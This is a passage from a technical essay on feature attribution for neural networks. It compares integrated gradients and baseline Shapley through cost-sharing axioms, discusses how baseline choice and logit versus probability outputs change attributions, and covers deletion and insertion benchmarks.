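In the first row, the last multiplication has two inputs, $x_3$ and the product $x_1x_2$, and each receives one half. The method then splits the product's half between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both layered calculations also violate symmetry, because they give unequal credit to features that are interchangeable in the function. Someone who wants to know how the network works might still want the explanation to include the order of multiplication, even though that order doesn't affect the output.

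An explanation that uses only the input-output function can still help people find a fault inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically. Integrated gradients could reveal this fault because the fault affected the network's outputs.

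### Paths from the baseline to the input

The theorems that narrow down the remaining methods come from the economics of cost sharing. To apply a cost-sharing rule to a model, we treat each feature's value as a person's demand, the output as the joint cost and the baseline as zero demand. Baseline Shapley then corresponds to the Shapley–Shubik rule, and integrated gradients to the Aumann–Shapley rule.

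Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gives a direct proof that additive cost-sharing rules can be written as sums of path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some route $\gamma(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and credits each feature with the change in output that occurs as that feature moves:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

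Integrated gradients uses the straight route, and baseline Shapley averages over $n!$ routes, one for each order of switching the features. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, relates these two rules, known in cost sharing as Aumann–Shapley and Shapley–Shubik, to ways of rationing something scarce. Aumann–Shapley corresponds to giving everyone the same fraction of what they claim, just as all features have completed the same fraction of their move at any point on the straight route. Shapley–Shubik corresponds to serving people one at a time in a random order.

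Sundararajan and colleagues used Friedman's theorem to claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They preferred the straight path because it is the simplest and they believed it was the only single path that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that baseline Shapley also satisfies all the axioms if averages over several paths are allowed.

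Their objections to Baseline Shapley were practical. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one ordering of them requires 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Baseline Shapley also runs the network on pictures that mix black pixels with real ones, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a black baseline, which passes only through darker versions of the same picture.

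### One more axiom selects the method

Sundararajan and Najmi turned to results by Friedman and Moulin to choose between the two methods on principle. They began with linearity, dummy, completeness, symmetry and affine scale invariance, which both methods satisfy, then considered two more axioms.

Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising its value in the input, with everything else fixed, must not lower its attribution. Adding proportionality to the shared axioms selects integrated gradients, and adding demand monotonicity selects baseline Shapley.

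The earlier fund that returns the cube of the total investment, $(x_1+x_2)^3$, shows how baseline Shapley violates proportionality. For investments of 5 and 1, the gradient along the straight path is $3(6\alpha)^2 = 108\alpha^2$ for both features, which averages 36. Integrated gradients therefore attributes $5\times 36 = 180$ to the investment of 5 and 36 to the investment of 1. For baseline Shapley, the investment of 5 adds $5^3 = 125$ to the return if it is included first and $6^3 - 1^3 = 215$ if it is included second, so its attribution is the average, 170. The investment of 1 adds 1 or 91, so its attribution is 46.

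Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, it attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. If we raise $x_1$ to 4, the output rises to 3, but $x_2$ is now the smaller feature and receives the whole attribution. Increasing $x_1$ has therefore reduced its attribution from 1 to 0. Under baseline Shapley, the same change raises the attribution of $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1.5.

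Sundararajan and Najmi give the wrong baseline Shapley values for this function at the input $(5,1)$. They report 2.5 and −1.5, which they interpret as $x_1$ raising the minimum and $x_2$ lowering it. With a baseline of zero, switching on either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, and switching on both raises it to 1, so each attribution is 0.5. Their figures would be correct if an absent feature were left out of the minimum instead of being set to zero, because the minimum would then be 5 with $x_1$ alone, 1 with $x_2$ alone and 1 with both.

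Friedman and Moulin show that proportionality and demand monotonicity are incompatible for cost-sharing rules that satisfy dummy and add up correctly over costs, so we have to choose between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and that how natural it is depends on the application.

Combined with affine scale invariance, proportionality also constrains attributions when the features are of different kinds, unlike the fund's dollars. Suppose a model of medical risk computes the cube of $0.1\,x_1 + 0.02\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is age in years and $x_2$ is blood pressure. Rescaling the units turns the formula into the cube of a plain sum, so the attributions must be in the ratio $0.1\,x_1$ to $0.02\,x_2$. Years and units of pressure can't be added directly, but the model has converted both into points of risk. Whether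 these points should be treated like dollars depends on whether a point from age means the same as a point from blood pressure.

### Why the imported theorems failed

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the cost-sharing theorems rely on the assumptions that a larger demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, and its attributions can be negative, so the uniqueness claims for networks were false as stated.

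Their simplest counterexample uses $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The output is 0 at both points. Consider a path method that makes a detour:

$$(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1)\to(1,0).$$

On the first leg, $x_1$ is 0 and the output stays at 0. On the second leg, $x_1$ rises and takes the output from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ receives 1. On the third leg, $x_2$ falls and takes the output back to 0, so $x_2$ receives −1. The attributions add up to the correct total of 0, but $x_2$ receives −1 only because of the detour, since its value is the same in the input as in the baseline.

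This method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. However, Friedman's theorem covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and such paths never give a negative attribution for this function. Cost sharing does not allow negative shares, so the theorem can leave out paths with reversals there, but the four axioms do not exclude those paths for networks.

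The detour also shows that completeness does not guarantee sensitivity, contrary to what Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested. For the function $x_1x_2 - x_1$, the output falls from 0 to −1 between the same two points. Only $x_1$ has changed, but the detour attributes 0 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. Completeness does imply sensitivity for methods, such as integrated gradients, that give zero to any feature whose value matches the baseline.

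Sundararajan and Najmi had tried to get round the difference between costs and networks by splitting each function into two costs. If a function's slope is never below −5, then adding $5x$ makes it non-decreasing, and we can write

$$f(x) = \big(f(x) + 5x\big) - 5x .$$

Both parts can now be treated as cost functions, and linearity lets us subtract one part's attributions from the other's. The argument also requires the method to give non-negative attributions for each part, which linearity and affine scale invariance do not guarantee. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a one-feature method that returns $f(x') - f(x)$, the change in output with its sign reversed. It satisfies both axioms but gives negative attributions for increasing functions.

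They repaired the results by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. This excludes both counterexamples. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. The same holds for ReLU networks if the paths do not run along the function's kinks. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, for example, the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on a kink, where the gradient does not exist, so integrated gradients is undefined.

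The repaired theorem still allows infinitely many methods, including integrated gradients and baseline Shapley. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then gave four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies:

| Conditions on the method | What singles out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| It uses a single path on which no feature turns back | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | Proportionality |
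| Completeness, linearity, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity |
| Attributions for polynomial approximations of a smooth function approach those for the function itself | Products of powers are divided in proportion to the exponents |

The first row corrects the original argument from symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit Lerma and Lucas with pointing out that symmetry restricts the path only when the two features have equal values. A method could take the straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others. Affine scale invariance rules this out, because we can rescale any baseline to $(0,0)$ and any input to $(1,1)$. Symmetry requires a straight path there, and the path remains straight when we return to the original units. But this row excludes baseline Shapley only by requiring a single path, which reduces computation without making the explanation more faithful.

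Symmetric monotonicity, in the third row, compares each feature's attribution divided by the distance the feature moved. If one feature's slope is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its ratio must be at least as large too. In the cube example, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the ratios must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 36 for both investments, while baseline Shapley gives $170/5 = 34$ for the first and 46 for the second.

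Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose, and they treat the distinctive axioms as signs of where integrated gradients is suitable. This is a more modest use of the theorems than Sundararajan and colleagues intended. Implementation invariance determines what information a method may use, but how the method divides the output among the inputs has to depend on why the user wants an explanation.

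### Are the axioms too strong?

A recent objection is that the shared axioms already leave too little choice. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness, dummy and linearity force every method to return nearly the same list when the model is nearly linear. That list is the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and baseline. The remaining part of the attribution is no longer than

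$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $M$ measures the function's greatest curvature. The number $L$ limits how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the function. If two functions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their attributions may differ by at most $L\varepsilon$.

For a linear model, $M$ is zero and the methods agree exactly, which seems desirable. The theorem is less informative about ordinary networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending it to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but $M$ grows as the smooth version approaches the real network. The assumption about $L$ also excludes integrated gradients. In the earlier example, adding a ripple to $x_1+x_2$ changed the output by at most 0.01 but moved the attributions from $(1,1)$ to $(11,-9)$, and a steeper ripple would move them further.

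They propose keeping linearity and giving up completeness and dummy. They first define attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then build other functions out of these. With two features between 0 and 1, one version attributes to $x_1$ the average output over all values of $x_2$, and vice versa. A serious drawback is that this version can give credit to a feature the model ignores. For the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$ at $x_1 = 0.2$, it attributes 0.2 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the output. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature would therefore want to keep the dummy axiom.

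### The function can mean the logits or the probabilities

A more basic difficulty is that a classifier computes several functions. Its last layer usually produces one number per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues define a network as a function with outputs between 0 and 1, which suits probabilities, but many researchers compute attributions for a single logit. Two networks can be equivalent under one of these choices but not the other. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, where $g$ can be any function. The probabilities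 do not change, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $g$.

Suppose a classifier's logits are $2x_1$ for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probabilities depend only on $x_1$. If we add $5x_2$ to both logits, the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the "cat" logit changes from $(2,0)$ to $(2,5)$. The integrated gradients and baseline Shapley attributions for the input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$ change in the same way. The second feature now has the larger attribution, although it has no effect on the classifier's choice between cat and dog.

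*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in VGG19, a standard image network. It uses Grad-CAM, an explanation method that builds a heat map from the gradients at a late layer. Altering the network strongly distorted the heat maps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

One reply is that the logits are the function to be explained, so networks with different logits are not equivalent and implementation invariance does not require their attributions to match. This is consistent, but it leaves open what a single logit represents. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the logits can be read as a description of the data, in which $e^{f_i(x)}$ divided by a constant is the joint probability of input $x$ and class $i$. On this reading, the gradient of the "cat" logit shows which changes would make a picture more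 typical of cat pictures. Some of these changes might also make it more typical of dog pictures by the same amount, and so have no effect on the classification.

To test this reading, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one so that the distribution implied by its logits was closer to that of the real pictures, and another so that it was further away. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the first network identified unimportant pixels better than those from an ordinary network, and gradients from the second did worst. However, the first network was less accurate than the ordinary one, classifying 72.2% of the test pictures correctly compared with 78.0%.

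The first network's gradients even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This fits the idea that logit gradients describe the data. It also suggests that a map's score on the deletion test depends partly on how well the map shows where objects usually are, whichever network is being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring deletion tests by changes in probability or accuracy, and avoiding logit gradients.

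Another reply is to explain the probabilities, which the added term cannot affect. But when a classifier is very confident, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input. With two classes, the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits, and at $p = 0.999$ this factor is about 0.001. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities from training can then dominate the gradient of the loss, which is closely related to the gradient of the probability. Integrated gradients is less prone to this problem because its path usually includes points where the classifier is less certain.

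A user can also explain the difference between two logits, since the added term cancels:

$$f_{\text{cat}}(x) - f_{\text{dog}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{cat}}(x)}{p_{\text{dog}}(x)} .$$

This explains why the classifier favoured "cat" over "dog". With many classes, subtracting the average of all the logits also removes the added term. Because the added term can differ between inputs, we can meaningfully compare two logits for the same picture, but not the same logit for two pictures. So if only the probabilities matter, the change in one logit between the baseline and the input, which attribution methods divide up, is not meaningful.

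Both the probability and the logit difference are safe from this manipulation, but they can give different attributions. Suppose the difference between two logits is $-2 + 2x_1 + 4x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Baseline Shapley attributes 2 and 4 to the features, so the second contributes twice as much as the first. For the probability, it attributes about 0.24 and 0.62, so the second contributes about 2.6 times as much. Each output can be calculated from the other, so the model's input-output behaviour does not determine which ratio to report. That depends on whether the user wants to explain a change in probability or in log-odds.

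## The view that the baseline is part of the question

People who ask why a bank refused them a loan usually have a comparison in mind. "Why was I refused when my neighbour was accepted?" needs a different answer from "Why was I refused when I was accepted last year?", although the refusal is the same. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both divide $f(x) - f(x')$ among the input features, so they explain why the model gave this output instead of its output for the baseline $x'$. Changing the baseline therefore changes the question, and we should expect the attributions to change too.

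Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as part of the question and regard attributions from different baselines as equally valid. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and make similar choices.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe how a user can choose a baseline to fit their question. A young applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know about things they can change, such as their lack of a high school diploma, rather than their age. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives an attribution of zero, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to the other features.

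Suppose a model's score is 0.1 points per year of age plus 3 points for a diploma, and the applicant is 22 and has no diploma. If the baseline is a 42-year-old with a diploma, the attributions are −2 for age and −3 for the diploma. If the baseline is a 22-year-old with a diploma, they are 0 and −3. The second list suits the applicant, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age. These methods always give an unused feature zero, but a zero may mean only that the feature has the same value in the input and the baseline.

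Scientists also have reasons to change the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues with a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. When the baseline was 0 °C everywhere, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, and were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. When the baseline was the average map for 1850–1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and midlatitude oceans stood out. Comparing 2022 with 2025, which was only 0.3 °C warmer, gave small attributions. A climate scientist could reasonably want any of these explanations.

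### One price, two signs

The earlier carpet, with 4 square metres at 3 dollars per square metre, shows how much can depend on the baseline. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients divides its price of 12 dollars equally between the area and the rate. Now compare it with an 8-square-metre carpet that the shop gives away, so that the baseline is $(8,0)$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the area is $8 - 4\alpha$ and the rate is $3\alpha$, which gives

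$$\phi_{\text{area}} = (4-8)\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = -6, \qquad \phi_{\text{rate}} = (3-0)\int_0^1 (8-4\alpha)\,d\alpha = 18 .$$

Both baseline carpets cost nothing, so both lists divide up the same 12 dollars, and yet the area's attribution has changed from +6 to −6. The minus sign is correct, because this carpet is smaller than the free one and a smaller carpet costs less at any positive rate. Baseline Shapley also gives −6 and 18, so the reversal does not come from the straight path. For a baseline with area $a$ and rate $b$, both methods give

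$$\phi_{\text{area}} = \frac{(4-a)(3+b)}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{rate}} = \frac{(3-b)(4+a)}{2} .$$

| Baseline carpet | Its price | Area's attribution | Rate's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No area, free | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 square metres, free | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 square metres, free | 0 | −6 | 18 |
| 8 square metres at 3 dollars | 24 | −12 | 0 |

The statement "the area raised the price" is therefore true for the first baseline and false for the others. As with the ratio of two Celsius temperatures, we can fix it by stating the missing choice. "Compared with a free carpet of 8 square metres, the area lowered the price by 6 dollars" is true of either method's attributions.

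Switching to Fahrenheit only changes how we describe the same day's temperature, but changing the baseline changes the question. It is therefore not an admissible transformation, and a method does not have to be invariant under it. The test of meaningfulness applies once we have fixed the baseline as a specific object, such as a black image. "A baseline of zero" is not specific enough, because 0 stood for black in one coding of the digits and white in the other. If we name the object and re-encode it along with the inputs, the statement that names it stays true under every re-encoding under which the method is invariant.

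A claim can also cover many baselines. "Compared with any smaller carpet, the area raised the price" is true whatever the baseline's rate, as long as the rate isn't negative. Claims like this are more useful than a single comparison, but checking them on a real network would take much more work.

### Baselines that people use by default

Most of this depends on users choosing a baseline deliberately, and often they don't. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, note that people commonly use a baseline with every feature set to zero. When they applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the method assigned no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. Any single-colour baseline has the same effect on pixels of that colour, because a pixel that equals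 the baseline always gets zero.

This correctly answers how the photograph differs from a black rectangle. But people look at the heat map to find out how the network recognized a killer whale, and they could easily conclude that it ignored the black skin. Sturmfels and colleagues give a more serious medical example. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but if a model flags a patient with that level as high-risk and the baseline is also 0, the attribution gives blood sugar no credit for the warning. It compares the patient with someone who has the same fatal condition, which is not a comparison any doctor would ask for.

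They considered several replacements, each with its own drawback.

| Baseline for a picture | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel as far as possible from its actual value | Contains a lot of information about the original |
| Blurred | Blur the picture | Favours fine detail over smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the whole range | Some pixels match the original by chance |
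| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to each pixel | Some pixels match the original by chance |

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by removing the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measuring how far the network's output for the correct class fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training photographs did better than most. The blurred baseline did as well as these when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble its method of removal. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each heat map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

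People also cannot choose a baseline by looking at the maps. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner indicated the correct label, and they confirmed that a network trained on these pictures relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced an outline of the digits that looked more sensible than an attribution map that correctly highlighted the corner.

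Results from images do not carry over to tabular data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six types of baseline using integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. Their five datasets had between 1,993 and 50,000 rows and between 11 and 561 features. For each combination, they replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured the drop in the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and remains informative when one class is rare.

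No baseline was best everywhere. Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random baseline. Averages of training cases and Gaussian noise around the input generally did well. Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better when it resembles the data. This is plausible, since drawing every column of a table independently can produce impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old who has been retired for 30 years. But they did not test this explanation, and they used small models, with a single hidden layer for three of the four methods. Constant baselines also did well, perhaps partly because Haug and colleagues had rescaled the continuous features to have a mean of zero, which would put a baseline of all zeros close to the average case.

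### Baselines hidden in the method

Rescaling matters even more for methods that do not let the user choose a baseline. Gradient times input, for example, always compares the input with zero. Higgs and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations, to predict all three variables a short time ahead. The network accounts for 99.99% of their variance on test data. In the original units, the system never reaches the state where all three variables are zero. After the usual rescaling, zero represents the average state. This routine data preparation therefore changes the question by changing the state that each input is compared with.

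They also varied the baseline of integrated gradients and kept everything else fixed. With the average state as the baseline, importance was about equal in the two lobes. With a state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance was close to zero nearby and grew towards the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues conclude that neither map is wrong. They give no numerical measure of the change, and the maps add up absolute values, which hides any sign reversals. The result still supports their warning that a variable may look important just because its value is far from the baseline's.

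LRP is harder to repair. Higgs and colleagues explain that each of its rules implies a separate reference point for every unit in the network, and that these reference points may not correspond to any single input. Across 500 states of the Lorenz system, attributions from two common rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, while those from a rule that passes on only positive contributions had a correlation of 0.68. People who use the positive-only rule can report that they used it, but they can't name an input whose output is being compared with the one they are explaining.

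### Putting the baseline on the decision boundary

If the question is why a classifier chose one class over another, a natural baseline is an input on which it is undecided. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) makes this a rule for binary classifiers. It says the baseline should be the closest point to the input that resembles the data and lies on the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of one half.

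Their search starts from any example and moves towards a randomly drawn example of whichever class is currently less likely, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches one half. Repeating the search gives several boundary points, and the user takes the one nearest to the input. Morasso and colleagues tried it on four synthetic datasets. The largest had 2,500 simulated brain images, each with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 were informative. In their examples, integrated gradients gave only positive attributions from the recommended baseline and a mixture of signs from others. They count this as an advantage, because a doctor needs to know which way each feature pushes the diagnosis.

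The positive signs come largely from the rule, however. The shortest line from a smooth boundary to the input leaves the boundary at a right angle, which is also the direction of the gradient. If $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, then $x - x' = t\,\nabla f(x')$ for some positive $t$, and near the baseline each feature contributes in proportion to

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial x_i} = t\left(\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \ge 0 .$$

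When the baseline is the nearest undecided case, every attribution will be positive or zero, whatever the model has learned, unless the gradient changes a lot between the baseline and the input. Consider an applicant who gets a loan despite large debts. The nearest undecided case has slightly larger debts, so debt receives a positive attribution. If the baseline were someone with no debts, debt would receive a negative attribution. Both attributions are correct, but a loan officer who saw only the first might not realize that the debts counted against the applicant.

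"Closest" also depends on the units. Suppose a bank's model depends only on income plus savings and is undecided when they total 40,000 dollars. An applicant has 30,000 dollars of each. If both are recorded in dollars, the nearest undecided case has 20,000 dollars of each, and integrated gradients divides the credit equally. If savings are recorded in thousands of dollars, the applicant's numbers are 30,000 and 30, and lowering the second number by 20 is enough to reach the boundary. The nearest undecided case then has about 10,000 dollars in savings and an income only two cents lower than the applicant's, so almost all the credit goes to savings.

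Integrated gradients is invariant under this change of units if we convert the baseline to the new units, but the rule selects a different baseline instead. So both the attribution method and the procedure for choosing the baseline have to pass the test of measurement theory. Rescaling every feature by its spread in the data would remove the dependence on units, but the nearest case would then depend on which applicants were in the dataset.

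### Averaging over many baselines

Another response is to avoid picking a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest random baselines for situations in which no particular one is compelling. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the equivalent for integrated gradients, known as expected gradients, which draws baselines from a distribution $D$ and averages the results:

$$\phi_i = E_{x' \sim D}\big[\phi_i(x, x')\big] .$$

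If the baselines are training photographs, few will be black where the killer whale is, so its black skin can receive credit. The attributions now add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over $D$. This suits someone who wants to know why an applicant's score is lower than average.

But somebody has to choose $D$, and Sturmfels and colleagues themselves ask whether they have "simply postponed the problem". In the carpet example, suppose a proportion $p$ of the baselines are free carpets of 8 square metres and the rest have no area and a rate of zero. The average attributions are

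$$\phi_{\text{area}} = 6 - 12p, \qquad \phi_{\text{rate}} = 6 + 12p .$$

The area's attribution is positive if fewer than half the baselines are large carpets and negative if more than half are. If exactly half are, it is zero, even though the area made a difference of 6 dollars in every comparison. Averaging requires choosing a mixture of carpets instead of a single carpet, and it can cancel out effects that a single baseline would reveal. A bank would face the same choice in deciding whether to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with accepted ones.

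Choosing a dataset does not settle which distribution to draw baselines from. Sundararajan and Najmi consider two yes-or-no features that are always equal, with half the cases at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$. The model multiplies the features, so its output for the input $(1,1)$ is 1. If we draw whole cases as baselines, the average output is $\tfrac12$, which leaves $\tfrac12$ to attribute, or $\tfrac14$ to each feature. If we draw each feature separately, as some versions of SHAP do, we also get the mixed cases $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The average output is then $\tfrac14$, which leaves $\tfrac34$ to attribute, or $\tfrac38$ to each feature.

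The spread of the distribution also matters. When Higgs and colleagues computed SHAP values for the Lorenz network using only real states close to the input, the importance map looked much like the one from the plain gradient. This makes sense, because they were now comparing the input with small changes to the current state. A wide distribution compares the input with the whole population. Anyone who reports an averaged attribution therefore has to describe the distribution as precisely as they would a single baseline.

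### The tests have baselines too

The usual experiments for finding which method and baseline describe the model most faithfully are deletion and insertion, and both require a baseline themselves. A deletion test replaces the pixels with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank picture and restores the pixels in the same order. In both tests, whatever stands in for the missing pixels is a baseline.

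In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods using each of 11 baselines, including fixed colours, random noise and shuffled pixels. They ran the tests on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image network. The ranking of the methods changed greatly between baselines, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable baseline.

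They show that this happens even with a linear model. Methods do best on tests that make the same comparison they do. In the earlier example of a linear model that predicts capital from two investments, setting the first, much larger investment to zero changes the prediction more than setting the second to zero, and gradient times input ranks the first higher. A one-dollar change has a larger effect when made to the second investment, which the gradient ranks higher. Picard and colleagues find that gradient times input and integrated gradients are among the best methods when the test replaces features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad are best when it adds random noise.

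If the test and the attribution share a baseline, a good deletion score still indicates that the method has found the features that matter for that comparison. If the baselines differ, a poor score may only mean that the attribution was made for a different comparison. The results above for photographs and tables have this limitation. Sturmfels and colleagues removed pixels by blurring them or replacing them with an average value, and Haug and colleagues used random noise, so neither study could show which baseline is best in general.

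Insertion rankings were much more stable. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the altered pictures used in the test. They measured how unusual each picture was by its distance from the nearest training picture, calculated from the network's activations. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were very unlike the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal pictures. They conclude that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly turn a strange picture into a familiar one.

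They also found a trade-off, because the existing baselines that removed more information from a picture also made it more unusual. Few baselines were neutral. In most cases, the network confidently predicted a class even when a picture consisted only of the baseline. Filling the gaps with a realistic image generator does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. Whether the test deletes the snow or the dog, the generator fills the gap with snow, and replacing the dog with snow adds to the evidence for a husky.

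They propose computing a neutral picture for each network. An optimization procedure adjusts a picture until all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no input. These pictures removed information more effectively than the other baselines while staying closer to the training data. They also looked very different for different networks, which supports their argument that a picture that seems empty to people may not be empty for a network.

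This is a problem for anyone who cares only about the input-output function. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different activations in their second-to-last layers, so they can have different neutral pictures. With those pictures as baselines, integrated gradients could give the two networks different attributions, and so would no longer satisfy implementation invariance.

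## The view that explanations describe the mechanism, in whatever coordinates

Two networks can compute the same outputs by different steps, as the two sorting programs do. Implementation invariance suits an explanation of what a model does, but an explanation of how it works should differ between such networks.

Suppose the carpet shop has two networks that multiply area by rate. One has a unit that multiplies them directly. The other uses the formula from the rectangle example, so it squares their sum and their difference, subtracts the second square from the first and divides by 4. Both charge 12 dollars for 4 square metres at 3 dollars per square metre. If an engineer deletes the unit that squares the difference, the second network charges 12.25 dollars, which is nearly right. But for 8 square metres at 1 dollar per square metre, it charges 20.25 dollars when the correct price is 8. Nobody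 could predict these errors from the original function alone, but they follow easily from a description of the network's steps. Someone who wants to repair or shrink a network needs that description.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare real networks of this kind. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one picture shows its output for every possible input. One of the networks, which draws a skull, evolved in Picbreeder, a search with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the usual training method. When they plotted each hidden unit's activation as a picture, the two sets of pictures looked radically different. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), units in the evolved networks often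 represent coherent features, while those in the trained copies are disorganized patchworks. Changing a weight in an evolved network tends to vary the output picture in ways people find meaningful, while in a trained copy it produces incoherent changes.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks that used procedures known in advance to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six procedures sort the list and inspect the result, and the other two count to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and scored how hard it was to use the networks' activations to tell each pair of procedures apart. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the activations clearly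 reflected whether a network sorted or counted.

Networks with 96% accuracy may still differ slightly in their outputs, but *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks whose outputs match exactly. One has feedback loops and the other has none, yet after a fixed delay they have the same output probabilities for every input. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

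On this view, it is acceptable that LRP and DeepLIFT attributions depend on a network's layers, but it is a flaw if they also change when someone writes the same steps differently.

### Changes that only rewrite the same steps

The simplest such change is to renumber the hidden units and move their weights with them. Unit numbers are arbitrary labels, so "unit 7 detects ears" means only that some unit detects ears.

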